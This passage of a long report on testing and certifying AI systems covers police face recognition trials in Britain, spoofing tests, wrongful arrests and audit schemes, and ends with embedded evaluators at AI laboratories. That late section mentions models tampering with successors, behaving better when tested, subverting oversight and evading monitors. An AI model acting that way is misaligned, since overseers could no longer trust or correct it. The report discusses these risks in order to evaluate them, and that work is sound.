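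The Home Office presented the purchase of Idemia's algorithm as its main response to the Cognitec findings, and planned to try it in operations in early 2026. Police reissued their guidance on checking matches by eye. The Home Office also asked the police inspectorate to examine how forces use face recognition. It did not announce a halt to searches with the Cognitec software in the meantime.

### Masks and photographs

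An attacker can hold a photograph, a screen or a mask in front of the camera. The international standard ISO/IEC 30107-3 describes how to test whether a system detects such fakes, which error rates to calculate and what to report. It doesn't set the number of attempts or a pass mark, so laboratories and certification schemes choose their own.

Many vendors display confirmation letters from the American laboratory iBeta. At its first level of testing, iBeta has typically tried to fool a product 150 times with each of six kinds of cheap fake. The product passes if none of the 900 attempts succeeds. A higher level uses more expensive fakes, such as realistic masks.

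If 150 attempts with one kind of fake all fail, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 2 per cent on its success rate. The true limit is higher because the laboratory reuses the same few fakes and faces. At a 2 per cent success rate, an attacker who could try 20 times would have a one-in-three chance of getting in. A buyer also needs to know how often the system rejects real users, which a vendor's short letter may leave out.

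A pass doesn't show whether the system can detect kinds of fake that the laboratory didn't try. It usually doesn't cover attacks that bypass the camera and feed synthetic video straight into the software, which require a different test. It also doesn't show whether the matcher can tell two real people apart.

These tests are most useful to a bank that checks customers through their phones, where an attacker tries to pass as someone else. A thief entering a shop wants to avoid looking like anyone on the watchlist, and a scarf may be enough. Biometric Update's *NIST unmasks results of presentation attack detection and image defect software testing* (2023) reports that NIST tested spoof-detection software against both impersonation and evasion. Some algorithms detected a few kinds of attack well, but none detected them all.

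### Do good scores make misuse easier?

Civil-liberties groups object that police and companies use laboratory scores to justify systems that the laboratory never tested. Tests on sharp photographs of consenting actors are a poor guide to how well a system will identify a suspect filmed by a doorbell camera. Benchmarks did not reveal the wrongful arrests in the United States or the failures at the pharmacy chain Rite Aid. Many of these groups would object even to a system that made no mistakes, because it would let the state identify anyone who walks past a camera.

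Defenders of testing reply that much of the critics' best evidence comes from laboratory tests. In 2019 NIST tested 189 algorithms on 18 million photographs of 8 million people. In one-to-one matching, false match rates often differed between demographic groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100. Most one-to-many algorithms wrongly matched women and African Americans more often, and African American women most of all. Some of the most accurate algorithms had similar false match rates across these groups, so the differences weren't inevitable. A buyer could use the results to choose a better product, as the Home Office eventually did. Singal (2026) reports in *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* that differences in one-to-one matching persist.

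Testing exposed the problem, but exposure did little by itself. In 2025, NPL found much the same pattern in British police software that NIST had described six years earlier. The Information Commissioner's Office's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) adds that Britain's data protection regulator learned of the bias only in late November 2025, despite regular contact with the Home Office and the police. NPL's report was dated October, but the testing arrangement had not required anyone to send it to the regulator.

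## Face recognition in use

Essex Police began using live face recognition in August 2024. Cameras on marked vans scan the faces of passers-by, and software from the Israeli company Corsight compares them with a watchlist of wanted and missing people. An officer looks at each alert before colleagues approach anyone. Two independent teams have since tested Corsight's software with volunteers at the same match threshold. One found that it recognised 89 per cent of the people it should have, and the other found that it recognised about 51 per cent.

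### Two tests at the same threshold

The higher figure comes from the National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026). As in its tests of Cognitec and Idemia, NPL used 401 volunteers and about 180,000 custody photographs, but this time it looked for the volunteers in street video. They had walked past police cameras nearly 4,000 times during five live deployments in London and Cardiff in the summer of 2022. At a threshold of 55, Corsight's software recognised them on 89.3 per cent of walks.

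To count false alerts, NPL took the volunteers off the watchlist and ran the video again. This produced seven, or 0.17 per cent of walks. The widely quoted rate of 0.017 per cent, or 1 in 5,700, is NPL's estimate for a watchlist of 18,000, a tenth of the size it tested. Dividing the measured rate by ten is reasonable, but all seven alerts came from three people, so the standard error is about three-quarters of the rate.

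Matt Bland and Jacob Verrey of Cambridge University ran the other test for Essex Police in February 2025. Wilding and Booth report in *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias* that 188 actors walked past police vans in Chelmsford while the cameras were in live use. Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause* reports that the system correctly identified 50.7 per cent of people on the watchlist and that wrong identifications were extremely rare.

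| | National Physical Laboratory | Cambridge |
|---|---|---|
| Match threshold | 55 | 55 |
| Correctly identified | 89.3 per cent | 50.7 per cent |
| People | 401 actors, extras and police cadets | 188 actors |
| Place and season | London and Cardiff, July and August | Chelmsford, February |
| Cameras | Recorded video from two police cameras at each site | Live cameras on Essex Police vans |
| Watchlist | About 180,000 custody photographs, plus the volunteers | Size not given in the force's summary; its ordinary lists average 2,000 |

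Several of these differences are too small to explain the gap. Even if each actor counted as a single trial, the Cambridge figure would have a standard error of under four percentage points. A longer watchlist mainly adds false alerts, and NPL's was very long. The mix of volunteers can't explain the gap either, since NPL's detection rates for men and women of each ethnic group ranged only from 86 to 94 per cent.

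The most likely cause is image quality. NPL's volunteers had their watchlist photographs taken to custody standard on the day they walked past the camera. The weather was bright, and staff had told them not to look down at their phones as they approached. Even so, the detection rate ranged from 84 per cent on one day in Oxford Street to 93 per cent at Piccadilly Circus. Weaker light, different cameras and different photographs could plausibly lower it much further.

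Essex's records offer some support for this. In *Equality impact assessment* (Jennings, 2026), the superintendent who authorises the deployments describes a day in October 2024 when the live system correctly flagged four people. Police later reran the footage at a threshold of 40 instead of 55, and the software flagged four more who appeared to be on the watchlist, though the officers couldn't be certain. The live system had apparently missed at least half of the people it should have flagged. In NPL's test, the same change of threshold raised detection only from 89 to 95 per cent. Eight people are too few to prove much, but this is what one would expect if Essex's street images generally produced lower scores.

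Different software versions may also have contributed to the gap. ecda's *Data Ethics Committee minutes* (2025) record that the force's outside advisers suggested bringing the two teams together to work out why their results differed. Essex Police's published response to the two studies, *Live Facial Recognition*, does not explain the difference.

### False alerts in a crowd

Suppose 50,000 people walk past the cameras and five of them are wanted. With a watchlist of 18,000, NPL's rates give about 8.5 false alerts and 4.5 true ones, so only a third of alerts are correct. At the Cambridge detection rate, less than a quarter of alerts are correct.

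| Watchlist | Detection rate | False alerts | True alerts | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18,000 | 89 per cent | 8.5 | 4.5 | 34 per cent |
| 18,000 | 51 per cent | 8.5 | 2.5 | 23 per cent |
| 2,000 | 89 per cent | 1.0 | 4.5 | 82 per cent |
| 2,000 | 51 per cent | 1.0 | 2.5 | 72 per cent |

The last two rows are closer to practice in Essex. They also show how much a police force can gain by keeping its watchlist short. A certificate for the software would not control the watchlist's length.

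Essex's actual record looks better still. Jennings counts 350 positive alerts and four false ones in 76 deployments that scanned 2,586,230 faces. At NPL's rate, scaled to a watchlist of 2,000, there would have been about 50 false alerts. NPL's estimate is based on three people and may be too high. Essex's crowds and watchlists also probably include a smaller share of Black people, who had most of the false alerts in NPL's test. Poor images also lower the scores of both strangers and wanted people, so the conditions that halve detection would also reduce false alerts.

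The count may also be too low, because an alert is recorded as false only if somebody realises it is. The force resumed deployments in April 2026. Biometric Update's *Essex Police resume Corsight AI LFR with 57 arrests, no false matches* relays a company announcement of 173 alerts and no false matches in 353,000 faces. Only 143 of those alerts led to an intervention, so presumably nobody confirmed the person's identity face to face for the other 30.

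Even the number of faces scanned is in doubt. Essex Police state on their website that the four false alerts came from "more than 108,000 faces", which would make the false alert rate 1 in 27,000 instead of 1 in 650,000. The larger total is more credible, since the force scanned 39,401 faces on one day in October 2024. The website also equates a false alert rate of under 0.2 per cent with fewer than one in 57,000 faces, but 0.2 per cent is one in 500.

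The website attributes all four false alerts to poor-quality watchlist images. Jennings's account is consistent with that for two of them. In the third, the image was of reasonable quality and the two people looked alike. In the fourth, the system matched a clear side-on photograph of a missing child to a stranger with a score of 75, far above the threshold. NPL saw no false alert above 61 in its test, so the test had not shown that a mistake like this could happen.

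### "No significant difference"

NPL judged the software equitable at a threshold of 55 because differences between demographic groups were not statistically significant. But there were only seven false alerts, so hardly any difference could have been significant. A threshold of 40 produced enough alerts to compare groups, and the false positive rate on the full watchlist was 10.2 per cent for Black women and 0.2 per cent for white women. There is probably a similar disparity at 55, where the three people with false alerts were a Black woman, a Black man and an Asian man. The absolute risk is small on a short watchlist. NPL's estimate of the false positive rate for Black women at 55, scaled to a watchlist of 2,000 photographs, is about 1 in 11,000, well below the 1 in 1,000 that British police guidance suggests.

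The Cambridge study found a significant difference in correct identifications. The system recognised about ten more Black people than white people in every hundred, so a wanted white person was more likely to walk past unnoticed. Accounts of the false matches conflict. Jennings says the study found no disparity, but Wilding and Booth report that four of the six people misidentified were Black, in a sample that was a quarter Black. Chance alone would produce four or more Black people among the six about 4 per cent of the time.

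Cambridge recommended a lower threshold, which would find more wanted people. The police's chief scientific adviser, Paul Taylor, advised against it. He calculated from NPL's data that lowering the threshold from 55 to 51 would add 1.7 percentage points to detection and 0.23 points to false alerts, and he thought the gain too small to justify the extra false alerts. The 0.23 figure can only come from the 180,000-image watchlist, which is 90 times as long as Essex's. Rescaled to Essex's watchlist, the change would still add about 15 false alerts for each additional wanted person found in the crowd of 50,000, so NPL's figures still support his advice. The case for it is weaker if Essex's actual false alert rate is as low as its records suggest.

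### The evidence Essex relied on

Essex had put the system on the streets before either test. In May 2025, Computer Weekly's *Essex Police discloses ‘incoherent’ facial recognition assessment* reported on an earlier equality assessment, which the campaign group Big Brother Watch had obtained. In it, the force promised to set the threshold "at 0.6 or above", where false positive rates were equal across groups. That finding was from NPL's test of NEC software, which Essex does not use. Each company chooses its own scale (on Idemia's, the best settings were above 3,000), so a fair threshold for one product doesn't show what would be fair for another.

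The force replied that its contract required the supplier to ensure sufficient testing, and that the system had made one false match in 1.7 million faces. It added that Cambridge was already testing the system, that NPL would follow, and that the company held an ISO 42001 certificate. It did not explain the borrowed threshold. Jennings's revised assessment states that any threshold is specific to the software, which in effect concedes the point.

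Essex also cited a "bias differential" of 0.0006, supposedly the lowest NIST had measured. Computer Weekly found nothing on NIST's website to support this. Jennings shows that the figure comes from subtracting a false match rate of 0.0005 for white women from one of 0.0011 for Black women. Subtraction hides that one rate is more than twice the other, and any system looks fair by this measure if its threshold is strict enough. NIST divides the highest group's rate by the lowest, across a wider range of groups. Corsight's ratio was 113, and at least 21 algorithms had lower ratios.

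The Information Commissioner's Office revealed in March 2026 that Essex Police had paused its deployments of live facial recognition. The last was on 26 August 2025, according to Computer Weekly's *Essex Police halts live facial recognition over bias and accuracy risks*. Jennings attributes the pause to three false alerts within nine days that August and to the Cambridge finding on bias.

Corsight received its BSI product certificate, the "AI Performance Mark of Trust", during the pause. Its February announcement (Corsight AI, 2026) lists bias, degraded data and governance among the areas examined, but gives no error rate, threshold or software version. BSI's *AI Performance* says the service verifies that a system meets the "claims made by the manufacturer". BSI's *Corsight AI is first biometric organization to undergo AI testing service* (2025) reports that Corsight had already gone through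 a related BSI service. Roberts (2025), in *AI Algorithmic Auditing and Dataset Testing (AA&DT) for the Medical Imaging Industry*, lists the client's own metrics, dataset and model as the inputs to that related service.

Checking a manufacturer's claims is worthwhile because it catches firms that exaggerate, but the manufacturer decides what to claim. If Corsight reports its accuracy on clear photographs, BSI can confirm that figure without showing a police force how accurate the system is when used from a van in Chelmsford in February.

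Essex nevertheless lists BSI's testing and the ISO 42001 certificate among its evidence on equality. Jennings attributes the certificate to the "Corsight software" instead of the company. He also writes that the algorithm "has passed" ISO/IEC 19795-1, but that standard sets out how to test biometric systems and report the results, and contains no pass mark for accuracy.

### No false alerts at Holyhead

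The Home Office tried live face recognition at the Welsh port of Holyhead in November 2025. Biometric Update's *No false alerts in UK POC of live facial recognition* reports that police scanned about 7,500 faces in eight deployments, made one arrest and had no false alerts. They used NEC's software at a threshold of 0.64, with watchlists of up to 4,868 people.

The trial scanned 7,500 faces without a false alert. By the rule of three, this excludes only false alert rates above about 0.04 per cent, or 1 in 2,500. That is enough to support the trial's target of 0.1 per cent, but at 0.04 per cent, a crowd of 50,000 would produce 20 false alerts. The trial also could not measure how often the system detected people on the watchlist, because nobody knew how many of them had passed through the port.

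### Wrongful arrests

American police mostly use face recognition to search a database for someone in a photograph or security video. According to *Peepers & Pixels* (2025), the first known wrongful arrest linked to such a search happened in 2020. That January, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for stealing watches from a shop. The software had matched a poor security image to his old driving licence photograph. A security contractor who had seen the theft only on video then picked Williams out of a photo lineup, and the police treated this as confirmation.

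The software's mistake was predictable, because a search without a threshold always returns the most similar face in the database, even if the thief isn't in it. The procedural mistake was to test that result with a lineup. The software had returned Williams because he resembled the man in the video, so anyone comparing the lineup with the video was likely to choose him too. *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (2026) investigates lineups in which the top search result is an innocent lookalike.

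Simple checks would have exposed some of the other errors. In 2023, Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff for a carjacking when she was eight months pregnant, although the woman in the video was not visibly pregnant. In New York in 2025, police jailed a man who was about eight inches taller than the suspect. In both cases the victim had picked the wrong person from a lineup after a face search. Wilding and Booth describe a similar case in Britain. Police arrested a man for a burglary 100 miles away, in a city he had never visited, after software confused him with another man of South Asian heritage.

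A more accurate algorithm would produce fewer false leads, but people may find the remaining ones harder to reject. *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (2026), a study sponsored by the US Department of Homeland Security, found that reviewers' ability to catch false matches depends on the algorithm and its security settings. One likely reason is that a good algorithm with a strict threshold mistakes one person for another only when the two look very much alike. An officer's check, which Essex presents as a safeguard, may therefore be least effective against the false alerts that such an algorithm still produces.

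### Rite Aid

The American pharmacy chain Rite Aid used live face recognition in hundreds of shops between 2012 and 2020. In December 2023 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, accused it of failing to take reasonable precautions. Rite Aid disputed the allegations but accepted a settlement that barred it from using the technology for five years.

According to the FTC, the system produced thousands of false matches. Staff followed customers, accused them in front of others and in one case searched an 11-year-old girl. One watchlist image set off more than 900 alerts in five days at over 130 shops, too many for one person to have caused.

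Rite Aid's management errors made the software's errors more likely and harder to detect. The FTC alleged that Rite Aid never tested the system's accuracy before using it, and that one supplier's contract disclaimed any warranty of accuracy. Staff added blurred images from security cameras and phones to the watchlist, which made false matches more likely. The company also failed to track false alerts properly, so it could not reliably tell that some images were causing hundreds of them. A product certificate that stated its conditions might have led Rite Aid to avoid the blurred images, and a competent audit of its procedures should have found the lack of monitoring.

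### Incidents without a denominator

*Accuracy and Fairness of Facial Recognition Technology in Low-Quality Police Images* (2025) cites an Innocence Project count of at least seven confirmed misidentifications in the United States, six of them of Black people. *What Happens to Accuracy* (2026) cites a count of more than a dozen wrongful arrests. These cases show that the harm is real and that police repeat the same procedural mistakes. They don't show how often a search leads to a wrongful arrest, because American police publish no national total of searches. Twelve wrongful arrests would be a rate of 1 in 1,000 if police had run 12,000 searches, but 1 in a million if they had run 12 million.

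The rise from seven to a dozen known cases may mean that police are searching more often, or that lawyers and reporters are better at finding cases, so it does not show that the software is getting worse. The true number is probably higher than either count, because a defendant has to learn that police used face recognition before the case can be counted. The racial pattern is consistent with the higher false match rates that laboratories have measured for Black people, but it also depends on whom police search for and whose photographs they hold.

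Incident records are even less informative about missed matches. Essex Police told their advisers that they could not determine whom the algorithm had missed, according to ecda's *Data Ethics Committee minutes* (2025) for November. After the restart in April 2026, the force's alerts rose from about 1 in 7,000 faces to 1 in 2,000. Corsight had updated its software during the pause, and it may now detect more of the wanted people who walk past. But the police may also have chosen places where wanted people are more common or put different names on the watchlist. Another test with actors could distinguish between these explanations, but the force's website lists none since the update.

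## Trial audits of whole AI systems

Rite Aid's failures involved its watchlists, staff and record-keeping as well as its software. A whole-system audit tries to examine all of these together. Few auditors publish what they find, and one of the most detailed accounts comes from researchers who audited a system they had built.

### A pass at 68 per cent

*Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald, 2026) examined the software behind RIOT, an art installation with a film that changes in response to a visitor's facial expression. A webcam captures the visitor's face, and the software classifies the expression as anger, fear, calm or surprise. The researchers used an assessment catalogue from Fraunhofer, a German research organisation. The catalogue is a long questionnaire on fairness, autonomy and control, transparency, reliability, safety and security, and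 data protection.

Nobody maintained the original software, so the researchers rebuilt it to fix the problems the audit had found. The rebuilt version classified 54 per cent of faces correctly. Its training photographs had no record of age, sex or race, so the researchers could not check it for fairness. They then trained a larger network on more photographs and added the missing labels. The new version scored 68.19 per cent on test images, which passed the 60 per cent minimum.

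The paper doesn't explain who set the minimum at 60 per cent or why. Presumably the researchers chose it, since nobody else took part in the assessment. The new version would have failed if the minimum had been 70, and the old one would have passed if it had been 50. The pass therefore adds little to the score itself, which shows that the software misreads nearly one face in three. That error rate may be fine in an art installation, where the worst outcome is a film that takes an odd turn, but it would be alarming at a border post.

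The 60 per cent also applied only to the average. Accuracy was 45.61 per cent for people aged 70 and over and 54.89 per cent for blurred images. (The figure for older people may come from very few faces, since 26 right answers out of 57 would give 45.61 per cent.) The researchers accepted both results because older people are not the installation's main audience and its operators can prevent blur. They also accepted a gap of 7.85 percentage points between racial groups, again without stating a limit. The racial labels came from another AI model that guesses race from a photograph, so that model's mistakes also affect the fairness result.

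The audit counted a rise in the model's average confidence, from 27 to 78.7 per cent, as a gain in reliability. But confidence is useful only if it matches how often the model is right. The old version was underconfident, since it was right 54 per cent of the time. The new one is right 68 per cent of the time, so it is overconfident by about ten points, which is arguably worse in a system whose users act on its answers.

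Autischer and colleagues assessed only reliability and fairness because they ran out of time for other dimensions that also carried medium risk. Their test images came from the same public collections as the training images, so the score doesn't show how well the software reads a visitor standing in a dark gallery.

The exercise was still worth doing because it exposed the missing demographic data and led to a better model, and the researchers are open about its limits. But their "self-certification" is a self-assessment and would not satisfy the EU's AI Act. The Act puts emotion recognition in the biometric category, where a provider without harmonised standards must use a notified body.

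### A domain, a minimum and a fresh sample

In 2019, the Austrian inspection company TÜV Austria began working with Johannes Kepler University Linz on an audit scheme that addresses several of the weaknesses in the RIOT audit. Its central idea, described in *Functional trustworthiness of AI systems by statistically valid testing* (Nessler, Hochreiter and Doms, 2023), is that an assessor needs three things before judging a learned system.

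1. A precise definition of the application domain, written so that someone can draw random cases from it.
2. Minimum performance requirements that follow from the risks of the application.
3. A statistical test of those requirements on independently drawn cases.

The definition of the domain has to include instructions for collecting test data. "Emotion recognition for art" is too vague because it doesn't specify whose face to photograph. For RIOT, the instructions might be to pick a showing, a visitor and a minute at random, and save the webcam image. They should also specify the camera and lighting. Nessler and colleagues require the description to be clear enough that engineers outside the project would interpret it consistently.

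The minimum comes from the risk analysis. Engineers ordinarily estimate how likely a failure is and plan around it, but under this scheme they decide the highest likelihood they can allow, and that figure becomes the pass mark. Different risks, including discrimination, can each have their own minimum. An assessor concerned about RIOT's older visitors would have set a minimum for them before the test.

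Testers must draw the test cases independently of the training data and keep them from the developers. Nessler and colleagues reject an official test set for certification. Once a certificate depends on a fixed set of images, information about those images will reach the training process, even if only through what engineers remember. NIST reduces this danger by withholding its photographs, but some danger remains because it reuses them.

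Whether a system passes also depends on the sample size. Suppose an assessor tests RIOT on 100 random visitors and wants 95 per cent confidence that its accuracy exceeds 60 per cent. The software must read at least 69 of them correctly. If its true accuracy is 68 per cent, it will fail slightly more than half the time. With 400 visitors, it needs 257 correct answers and will pass about 95 per cent of the time. A developer whose product only modestly exceeds the threshold therefore has good reason to pay for a larger test.

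The AI Act asks for representative training sets, but a model can learn from a representative set and still treat groups differently. Only a test of the finished model will show whether it does. Nessler and colleagues are right about this, but they go too far in calling rules about training data "at best futile", because checking the data for gaps is an easy way to spot likely problems early. The RIOT researchers could not find enough photographs of people over 70, and their model did worst on that group.

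### What TÜV Austria's auditors found

TÜV Austria has since used its catalogue to audit several AI systems in production. *Safe and Certifiable AI Systems* (Schweighofer, Brune and colleagues, 2025) lists common faults: data leakage, poorly defined domains, neglected biases and a lack of controls for drift.

Data leakage means that information about the test cases reaches the model during development, so the test score is too high. It can happen when a developer collects data, for example if photographs of one person end up in both the training set and the test set. It can also happen during processing. The RIOT researchers turned 23,630 photographs into 259,930 by adding ten altered copies of each, with changes such as blur or darker lighting. If a developer made the copies first and then set aside a random fifth of all the images for testing, practically every test image would have a near-twin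 in the training set. (The RIOT model scored ten points lower on test images than on training images, which suggests that its developers avoided this.)

A good score is impossible to interpret if the domain is poorly defined. A supplier might report 99 per cent accuracy on "faces in shops" after testing only in brightly lit supermarkets. NPL found neglected bias in the Cognitec software, whose low average error rate hid a high rate for Black women. Drift means the cases change after the test, as when a shop moves its camera or its customers put on winter scarves. Without a control that detects drift, the owner keeps relying on a result that no longer applies.

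These are elementary mistakes, and machine learning textbooks warn against most of them. Auditors still keep finding them in working products, which is a good argument for outside audits. These findings also benefit TÜV Austria, which has set up a joint venture called Trustifai to market its auditing expertise, so it would be useful to have a count of faults from someone who doesn't sell audits.

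Other auditors cannot easily check the scheme. TÜV Austria described an early version in *Trusted Artificial Intelligence* (2021), which covered supervised learning (training on labelled examples) in low-risk uses. *Practical Application and Limitations of AI Certification Catalogues* (2025) notes that this white paper only summarised the catalogue, which was not public. A rival laboratory that doubted a verdict could repeat the statistical test if it knew the domain and the minimum, but it could not repeat the rest of the audit.

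The scheme also leaves open who decides what risk is acceptable. If the client writes the risk analysis, the client in effect sets the pass mark. Levy and Perl propose giving that decision to a public authority, which would suit this scheme well. Nessler and colleagues acknowledge that random sampling can't measure the risk from deliberate attacks.

### Interviewing the people around the model

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built an audit around people and records instead. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, describe a process in which an outside assessor interviews everyone from the executives who ordered a system to the people it affects. The assessor also collects data, code and test results. A grid then rates each stage of the project as lagging, basic, intermediate or industry-leading, with one mark for how the team worked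 and another for what it produced. The system as a whole receives one of four ratings:

1. The assessor did not have enough access to judge.
2. Access was adequate, but the system falls short of baseline expectations in the industry.
3. The system meets the baseline, but there is no evidence that it follows best practice.
4. The system meets best practice and state-of-the-art standards.

The first rating is a good idea because the assessor records in the report that a company refused to hand over its test results. Normally such a company would just go without a certificate, and outsiders would not know why. They would still learn of the refusal only if somebody published the report, which Kim and colleagues leave to future work.

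Two of the researchers tried the process on a tool that tagged business documents for a large private firm and on a system that helped a public agency allocate housing assistance. They interviewed four people about the first and seven about the second. The firm built the tagging tool because its leaders wanted to show they were doing something with AI, although there was little evidence that it would work. The firm had not properly consulted the staff who were supposed to use the tool. One designer described the project as "building something that no one was asking for", and the firm never deployed it. At the housing agency, a staff member wanted to know how the model affected the people it ranked but had no way to find out. Three successive teams had worked on that model, which made much of the early reasoning hard to recover.

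No accuracy test would have found these problems. But the researchers did not collect the systems' data, performance results or documentation, which make up the other half of the method. An assessor with only these interviews would arguably have to give both systems the first rating. The firm had also shut down the tagging tool before the assessment began, so the interviews could explain why it failed but came too late to prevent the failure.

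Six practitioners in auditing and governance then heard a ten-minute presentation and gave their opinions. Most thought the process was comprehensive and easy to learn. Some worried that different assessors would reach different judgements. One, a lawyer at a large car company, could not imagine any organisation he or she had worked with agreeing to third-party assurance. Kim and colleagues concede that companies currently lack an incentive to do so. (The accounting firm PwC, which sells assurance, was among their sponsors.)

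The top rating has the same weakness as the AI Act's reference to the state of the art, because the best system can earn it even when all the systems are poor.

### Forty-four requirements and seventeen applications

In *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (October 2026), Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues asked what any robustness audit ought to include. They extracted 43 requirements from 74 of the 2,890 records they found in a literature search, and asked 128 practitioners to rate each requirement. About 81 per cent of the ratings expressed agreement. In response to the practitioners' comments, the researchers added a requirement about components that outside suppliers control.

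The paper usefully distinguishes a robustness test, which shows how a system behaved under certain conditions, from an audit, which assesses whether such evidence is enough to support a specific claim. By this definition, Essex Police had test results but no audit of whether NPL's test in summer light supported a claim about the system's performance in Chelmsford in February.

The high level of agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Practitioners can support a requirement in a survey without having to pay for it, and when nearly every requirement gets strong support, an auditor with two weeks can't use the ratings to decide what to leave out. Owotogbe and colleagues say it is still unknown how well the requirements work in real audits.

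In 2025 the Singapore government's AI Verify Foundation paired 17 organisations using generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. They tested particular applications, such as a hospital's tool for summarising medical records, rather than the underlying language models. Hardly anyone had suitable test data, so people had to create realistic and difficult cases for each application. The participants also found that checking only the final answer often wasn't enough, and that a language model could help grade the answers if people checked its grading first. The pilot issued no certificates, but it suggests that a general model is much easier to test when it is used for one specific task.

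### Models without a defined use

The developer of a general-purpose model can't give an assessor a list of the model's uses. Nessler and colleagues think the assessor can still sample typical first requests and measure how often the answers are acceptable. This test would miss users who keep rewording a request until they get what they want.

The most serious risks may also arise before anyone outside the company uses the model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why testing the finished model shortly before release is too late. A model used inside the company could do damage there, for example by tampering with its successor. Much of the risk depends on the company's monitoring and procedures as well as on the model. And a model may behave better when it recognises that it is being tested.

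Apollo Research, a former nonprofit, now a company, that tests models for deceptive behaviour, wants evaluators to work inside AI laboratories. In autumn 2026 two laboratories agreed to versions of this. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced on 15 October that the company had begun giving "employee-like" access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the company's first assessors.

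| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Employee-like, with company equipment and internal tools | Training, evaluations and internal use of models, within agreed rules | A handful of models, selected evaluations and past transcripts |
| Control over publication | Anthropic can require redactions but has no veto | OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay | OpenAI can request redactions and bars results on internal-only models |
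| What the assessor may say about limits | Whether redactions affected its findings | The conditions and limitations of its work | What access it requested, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions |

METR sent six people to Anthropic, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that they have workspace in the company's offices. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) emphasises that the company cannot block their conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months at OpenAI looking for signs that models try to subvert their own training or oversight.

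The terms in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* are tighter. The pilot lasts six weeks from early December. OpenAI approves the staff and decides on any request for further access. Transluce accepts no payment, although OpenAI covers the computing costs. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's, although OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

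Refusing payment removes one motive for leniency, but Transluce still has another, because it hopes to return for a fuller assessment in early 2027 and would need OpenAI's permission. The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is a larger concern, since Apollo Research's argument for embedding evaluators is largely about models that the public never sees.

### METR's first reports from inside

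METR published two reports on 5 November that show how such terms work in practice. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR listed the important kinds of evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers can at least see where the gaps are.

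The second report, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), accepted that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had in mid-July were low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold. An assessor controlled by Anthropic would have been unlikely to publish that disagreement.

It also shows how far the field is from a pass mark that two evaluators could apply and agree on, as two laboratories could when measuring the opening pressure of a valve. Anthropic's staff and METR's evaluators had studied much of the same evidence, but they could not settle whether a threshold had been crossed. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers on both sides were very uncertain about it.

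### From an evaluation to a certificate

METR and the other assessors report what they found and how sure they are, whereas a certifier decides whether something meets a stated requirement. Nobody has yet written requirements that would let an assessor certify that a general-purpose model will not undermine human control, and the AI Act doesn't require such models to be certified.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks it is premature to talk of "verifying" and "auditing", because AI companies do not make standardised claims about safety that an outsider could confirm or refute. There is also no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape control. Companies report scores on alignment tests, but training may simply have taught the models to do well on those tests.

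Some narrower claims could be checked now. Suppose a company states that automated monitors cover at least 99 per cent of the sessions in which its models work unsupervised. An assessor with access to the full records could draw 300 sessions at random. If the monitors covered all 300, the assessor could use the rule of three to support the claim with 95 per cent confidence. It is much harder to establish whether a monitor would detect misconduct. The assessor could stage misconduct and count how often the monitor detects it, but a capable model might misbehave in ways that nobody thought to stage.

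A certificate would also need a test method that a second team could repeat with the same result. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, said of the METR arrangement that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes. Someone other than the company being audited would have to set the pass mark. Frequent retraining would also require frequent reassessment, as it does for any product certificate.

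Secrecy is less of an obstacle than it seems. Ordinary certifiers publish far less of their evidence than METR did, and buyers accept this partly because an accreditation body can inspect the certifier's files. No such body oversees evaluators of AI models. Transluce will give its unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which is independent of OpenAI's management but part of the same organisation. A public authority with the right to read the full reports could check these evaluators as UKAS checks certifiers.

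An authority that accredits evaluators would need criteria for judging them, and some exist in outline. Transluce will document its working conditions against AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard on the minimum conditions for an independent evaluation. Anthropic says evaluators should be experts in how evaluations go wrong and should hold no shares in the company they assess. The EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose models calls for outside evaluators with expertise in the relevant risk, experience in testing models and adequate information security. An authority could apply these criteria today, but it would be accrediting people to use methods that, according to Cotra, do not yet work well enough to support a certificate.

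## Case histories from aviation, medical devices and electrical goods

Companies sold certified aircraft, medical devices and electrical goods long before anyone certified AI, so people in these industries have already seen how certificates fail. The table shows what the checkers examined in four cases and who paid them.

| Case | What the certificate or approval covered | Who checked | Who paid the checkers |
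|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing 737 MAX | The aircraft's design | The US aviation regulator, with Boeing employees acting on its behalf | The public, and Boeing for its own employees |
| PIP breast implants | The maker's quality system and design file | TÜV Rheinland | The maker |
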